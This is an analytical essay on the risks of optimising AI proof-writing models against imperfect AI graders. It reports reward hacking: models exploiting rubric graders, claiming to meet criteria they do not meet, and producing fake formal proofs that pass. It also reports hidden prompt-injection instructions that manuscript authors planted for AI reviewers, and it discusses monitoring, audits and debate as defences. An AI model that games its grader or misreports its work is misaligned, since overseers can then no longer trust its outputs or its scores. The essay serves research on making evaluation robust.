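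*ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes a public site where people can post AI-generated proofs, find gaps, repair them and get credit for checking. The site would also record failed attempts so that others don't repeat them. Trombetti has already posted some AI-generated papers there without checking every detail, which he describes as part of the experiment. If many authors do the same, the site will need far more volunteers than a journal does, and they will mostly be the same specialists who are already short of time.

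## What happens when the author is optimised for the grader?

An olympiad contestant submits one solution per problem. A mathematician who sends a journal a faulty proof may wait months for the verdict and lose the trust of some colleagues. Olympiads and journals therefore deal mostly with authors who believe what they have written and who get few attempts. An AI developer can have a model write hundreds of proofs of the same theorem, keep the one that an AI grader scores highest, and train the next model on the scores. If the grader sometimes passes wrong proofs, selection and training will both tend to turn up wrong proofs that pass, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone.

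### How extra attempts multiply false passes

If a grader passes 5% of wrong proofs and a model makes 16 independent wrong attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a grader that passes only about one wrong proof in 312.

The reliability of a pass also depends on the share of submitted proofs that are correct. If 100 of 1,000 proofs are correct, a grader that passes 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones will pass 95 correct proofs and 45 wrong ones, so only 68% of the proofs it passes are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 were correct, the figure would be 16%.

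*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses what happens when a developer keeps sampling and submits a random attempt from those that passed. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, and let the grader pass a share τ of correct attempts and a share f of wrong ones. Each attempt then passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), and after N attempts the chance of submitting a correct proof is

(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

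The second factor is the chance that anything has passed, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of passes that are correct, which extra attempts don't change. For the grader that passes 95% of correct and 5% of wrong proofs, the results are:

| Attempts | 1 attempt in 10 is correct: something passes | Submitted proof is correct | 1 attempt in 100 is correct: something passes | Submitted proof is correct |
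|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 4 | 45% | 31% | 22% | 3% |
| 16 | 91% | 62% | 62% | 10% |
| 64 | 100% | 68% | 98% | 16% |

On the harder problem, 64 attempts almost guarantee a pass, but the developer will submit a wrong proof 82% of the time.

Human experts found a similar pattern when they rechecked solutions that an automatic grader had passed in *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). When a small model had needed two attempts to get a pass, 28% of the passes were wrong. This rose to 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight, because a model that keeps failing probably can't solve the problem. Two AI judges put the error rate for five to eight attempts at only 24% and 13%.

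Even a moderately unreliable grader can remove most of the benefit of extra attempts. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested this with a small model that solved 21% of school mathematics problems at the first attempt. With 32 attempts and a perfect grader to choose among them, it solved 77%. Randomly reversing 10% of the grader's verdicts cut this to 53%, and reversing 30% cut it to 29%. Taking the model's most common answer, without a grader, gave 46%. A developer can't use that method for proofs, because they have no short answer to count.

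These calculations assume independent attempts. A model that makes the same mistake every time benefits less from trying again, so the 56% may be too high. But a developer can show the model the grader's criticisms, which makes later attempts, including wrong ones, more likely to pass.

NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IMO did this on a large scale. Moshkov and colleagues had it write 384 proofs for each problem in the first round and up to 192 revisions, guided by AI graders' comments, in each later round. It accepted a proof only if the proof got full marks in all 16 separate judgments. This guards against grading errors that vary from one judgment to the next, but it can also reject many sound proofs. If each judgment independently passes a sound proof 95% of the time, only 44% of sound proofs will get all 16 passes.

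Requiring graders to be unanimous doesn't catch errors that they share. NVIDIA's AI graders estimated the system's total at about 32 points, whereas the official graders gave it 30. The extra points were all on Problems 3 and 6, the two it hadn't solved. An AI jury that had played no part in the search made the same mistake, which Moshkov and colleagues call a shared blind spot. Two points out of 42 is a small error for a system that had tried so many proofs, but it occurred on the problems where the developers most needed to know how close they were.

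*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a similar rule that accepts a proof only if it passes all eight checks. Telling the grader to search for errors is another way to be strict, but in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), graders prompted to do this wrongly flagged up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

### Training a model on marking-scheme scores

Unlike selection, training changes the model, making it more likely to write whatever the grader rewards. In a common method, the model writes several proofs of the same statement and the grader scores each one. The training program then adjusts the model to make proofs with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. It repeats this for thousands of problems.

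In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a small model to write olympiad proofs. They collected about 5,000 problems and had Gemini 3 Pro draft a marking scheme for each. A cheaper model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 16 proofs per problem, each from 0 to 7.

To choose the grader's instructions, they compared five prompts on 438 solutions that people had already marked. They measured errors after subtracting each problem's average score, because marking all 16 proofs too high by the same amount doesn't change which ones the training rewards. A prompt requiring strict adherence to the marking scheme had the smallest average error, 1.21, against 1.36 to 1.57 for the other four. The prompt with the largest error also told the grader to be very careful and strict, and warned it that language models often bluff, so a stern tone can't explain the difference.

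After this training, the model's score on ProofBench rose from 33.3% to 44.9%. On IMO-ProofBench, another set of olympiad problems, it rose only from 39.5% to 40.0%, well within the margin of error. The team had borrowed its approach to marking schemes, and its chosen prompt, from the ProofBench project, so some of the larger gain may come from learning to write what that kind of scheme rewards. But the model's score also rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on problems whose final answers a program can check, so it had probably become better at mathematics too.

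A member of the team read some of the proofs and found no clear evidence that the model was exploiting the grader. On most problems, this reader agreed with Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the final tests. The largest disagreement was over a long calculation for Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, which the reader judged wrong because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. These findings are encouraging, but one person reading a sample could easily miss a habit that the AI grader also misses.

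### When the reward rises and quality doesn't

The best-measured failures come from medicine and general science rather than proofs, and the studies mostly use stronger AI judges in place of human experts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on scores from GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, then had a panel of three much stronger models regrade its answers. Each of the three agreed with human experts about as well as human graders typically agree with each other.

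The training score rose sharply, but the panel's score soon levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the marking-scheme items the model had just started to get credit for. During training, the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, didn't contain the credited claim, or was merely on the same topic.

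A better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the wrong credit to between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The model still learned to write for the marking scheme. When comparing medical answers, the panel preferred the trained model's answer 86% of the time if it used the scheme, but preferred the original model's answer 78% of the time if it judged overall quality without the scheme. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer and less accurate. About 90% of the points in these schemes were for including something, and few were for avoiding mistakes.

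A marking scheme for a proof has a similar imbalance, because the person writing the scheme can list the expected milestones but not every possible false step. This should do less harm in proofs if a fatal error limits the whole score, as it does at an olympiad.

Training against a grader can make answers worse. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model's score from the training grader kept rising to 72%, but the score from a stronger grader for the same medical answers peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then fell. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak.

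Two other studies describe behaviour that would be especially harmful in proofs. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the marking scheme even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation. Its scores fell when the researchers told the grader to stop rewarding such claims. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that throughout training, graders sometimes gave credit for required content that was completely absent.

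A grader's overall error rate is a poor guide to how much its errors will harm training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends more on whether the model can find and reproduce those errors. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when trained with correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker.

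*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a simple task of this kind. A model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, but the checker looks only at the last pair. An answer with only the last pair correct gets the same reward as one with all six correct, so the reward gives the model no reason to get the other five right. A proof grader that reads only the conclusion and a few familiar milestones would likewise give a model no reason to get the rest of the proof right.

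A model can also game a formal proof checker if the surrounding software has loopholes. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports a sudden jump in its model's pass rate after about 80 training steps. The jump was traced to fake proofs, and the reward had to be repaired.

### Should the reward include partial credit?

If a grader gives only pass or fail, a model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, because no attempt scores above the average. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts, there is an 85% chance that all of them fail. Partial credit lets training favour the better of the failed attempts.

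Grading on a scale also preserves the difference between nearly correct proofs and hopeless ones. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes a proof for Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO that an expert scored 6 out of 7. A pass/fail grader rejected it over one incorrect inequality and one false side claim. Training a model on that verdict would have discouraged an argument that needed only a small repair.

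But partial credit can teach a model to do only the easy part. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested rewards for meeting two requirements, one of which the model initially met much more often than the other. When each requirement earned half a point, the model could end up learning only the easier one, whereas it could learn both if it had to meet both to earn anything. In some cases the reverse happened, so neither kind of reward is always better.

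Chen's complaint about olympiad marking schemes that contestants can exploit also applies to training AI models. Suppose a model can either earn 3 points every time by writing out the standard milestones, or attempt a full proof, which earns 7 points 30% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2.1. Training would favour the milestones. If an unfinished proof could earn at most 1 point, training would favour attempting the full proof.

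One of QED-Nano's schemes gives 1 point for stating or proving an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it eventually repeats. These points add up, so a model could earn the first one by stating the inequality without proving it. The scheme limits this by listing claims that earn nothing and errors that cap the total.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) uses a coarser scale that seems safer. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. A proof must essentially solve the problem to get the half mark, so a model can't earn it just by reaching milestones. NVIDIA largely followed this design for its IMO system. We can't tell from the results whether this scale is better than QED-Nano's seven-point one, because the two projects differed in many other ways,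 including model size. A fair test would train the same model both ways and have experts mark the proofs.

### People manipulate graders too

Human authors sometimes optimise for the grader as well. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that in July 2025 arXiv had 18 manuscripts containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers. These ranged from a plain request for a positive review to a detailed evaluation framework. One defence was that the instructions were traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The paper rejects this because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. Among publishers, Elsevier banned AI from peer review, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it.

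Finding such an instruction doesn't prove that it worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried a real one on a language model, which mentioned weaknesses despite being told not to. The model's review was very positive with or without the instruction.

Later controlled studies did find effects. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that hidden instructions raised ratings in several AI review systems, although some models resisted them much better than others. In one study, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. Journals can search for hidden text and ban it, but they can hardly ban authors from revising a paper until an AI reviewer rates it highly, and many of those authors will just be trying to write more clearly.

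Human reviewers can also cheat without AI. In 2021, the computer scientist Michael Littman warned in Communications of the ACM about collusion rings, groups of researchers who secretly arranged to give each other's conference papers good reviews. Adding more reviewers does little to prevent this if the new reviewers belong to the same ring.

### Which defences have evidence behind them?

Training can exploit a marking scheme even when it is kept secret, although secrecy does stop a contestant from copying it. Mahmoud and colleagues gave their models only the questions during training, and the models still learned what the grader would credit. A secret scheme is more useful for a single final test, provided the developer doesn't get repeated scores from it.

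Some direct evidence supports changing the marking scheme during training. Yang and colleagues hid a random 30% to 50% of the marking items at each step, so that no single item earned points every time. This raised the scores the stronger grader gave late in training by up to 7 percentage points, but scores still declined. In the science experiment, the largest model lost 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise found that revising schemes using better and more varied answers delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

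A grader that played no part in training can reveal that something has gone wrong, as it did in both the medical and science experiments. It gives more protection if its mistakes differ from those of the training grader. In the pile of 1,000 proofs, a second grader with the same error rates and independent errors would raise the share of correct proofs among the passes from 68% to 98%. If it instead passed half of the wrong proofs that the first had passed, the share would rise only to 80%.

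Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which training against one judge also produced answers that fooled a separate, supposedly trustworthy judge. They also cite an estimate that nine leading AI judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Developers can also weaken a separate grader by repeatedly using its scores to choose between versions of a model.

Before training starts, an audit with planted errors can measure how many wrong proofs a grader passes. But the model may then learn to make errors that the audit didn't include. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that resisted deliberate attacks but was still exploited during training. In another study they cite, the share of wrong answers a grader rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. The audit therefore needs repeating with proofs that the current model has written and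 people have marked.

Researchers can also plant a weakness in the grader and test whether monitoring catches a model exploiting it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that models learned to exploit six of eight planted biases and that an AI auditor flagged all six of those runs. This is good evidence that monitoring can work, though a natural weakness may be harder to notice than a planted one.

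The arithmetic implies that attempts should be limited, and the human checks by Rao and colleagues support this. Such limits are hard to enforce because a company can make thousands of attempts privately and submit one. At the IMO, the official graders saw only one proof per problem from NVIDIA, so the company couldn't use their scores to choose between proofs. Its search could still favour proofs that exploited any weakness the official graders shared with its AI graders. Even an accurate count of submissions therefore needs to include the number of attempts behind each one.

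### Questioning the author

Journal referees often ask an author to explain a doubtful step. A grader could similarly ask an AI model to state the exact theorem it is using, say where a source proves it, or work through the step for a particular number. In First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT attributed a theorem to Guth. If the referees had asked it for the theorem's wording, they could have compared the answer with his paper. The answers have to be checkable, because a model that has learned to write persuasive proofs may also give persuasive answers.

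A model can also change its explanation between questions. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, AI safety researchers then at OpenAI, proposed questioning a separate copy of the model that hadn't seen the later discussion. If two copies define a crucial term differently, the proof may depend on switching between the meanings.

In debate, a second model does the questioning. One model defends the proof, the other attacks it, and a judge decides which is right. Suppose a proof has 1,024 steps and one is false. The critic identifies which half contains the error and repeats this on the remaining steps. After ten rounds the judge has to check only one step, which might be manageable even for a judge who could never read the whole proof.

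But the critic has to know where the error is. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that a dishonest debater can divide a false claim into many plausible pieces, so that even a critic who is sure the conclusion is wrong can't find the false piece. A critic who has to guess among 1,024 steps has about a 0.1% chance of picking the false one. The judge could rule against any argument this tangled, but then an honest author with a long, difficult proof would lose too.

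In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which an honest side can win without much more computation than its opponent. Their mathematical guarantee holds only if small errors in judging parts of an argument don't greatly change the verdict on the whole argument. Long proofs may not meet this condition, because small doubts about many steps add up.

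Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they couldn't read. They were right 88% of the time after watching two models debate, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could often settle a question by quoting the story, which is rarely possible for a doubtful step in a proof. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks that year, including mathematics. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed when they had no such advantage.

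Gupta and Joshi's list of ten kinds of defence includes neither debate nor cross-examination, so there is much less evidence on how well these methods work when a model trains against them. As a first test, researchers could mix models' false proofs of MathArena's altered theorems with correct proofs, then count how often a critic helps the judge find a real error and how often it persuades the judge to reject a correct proof.
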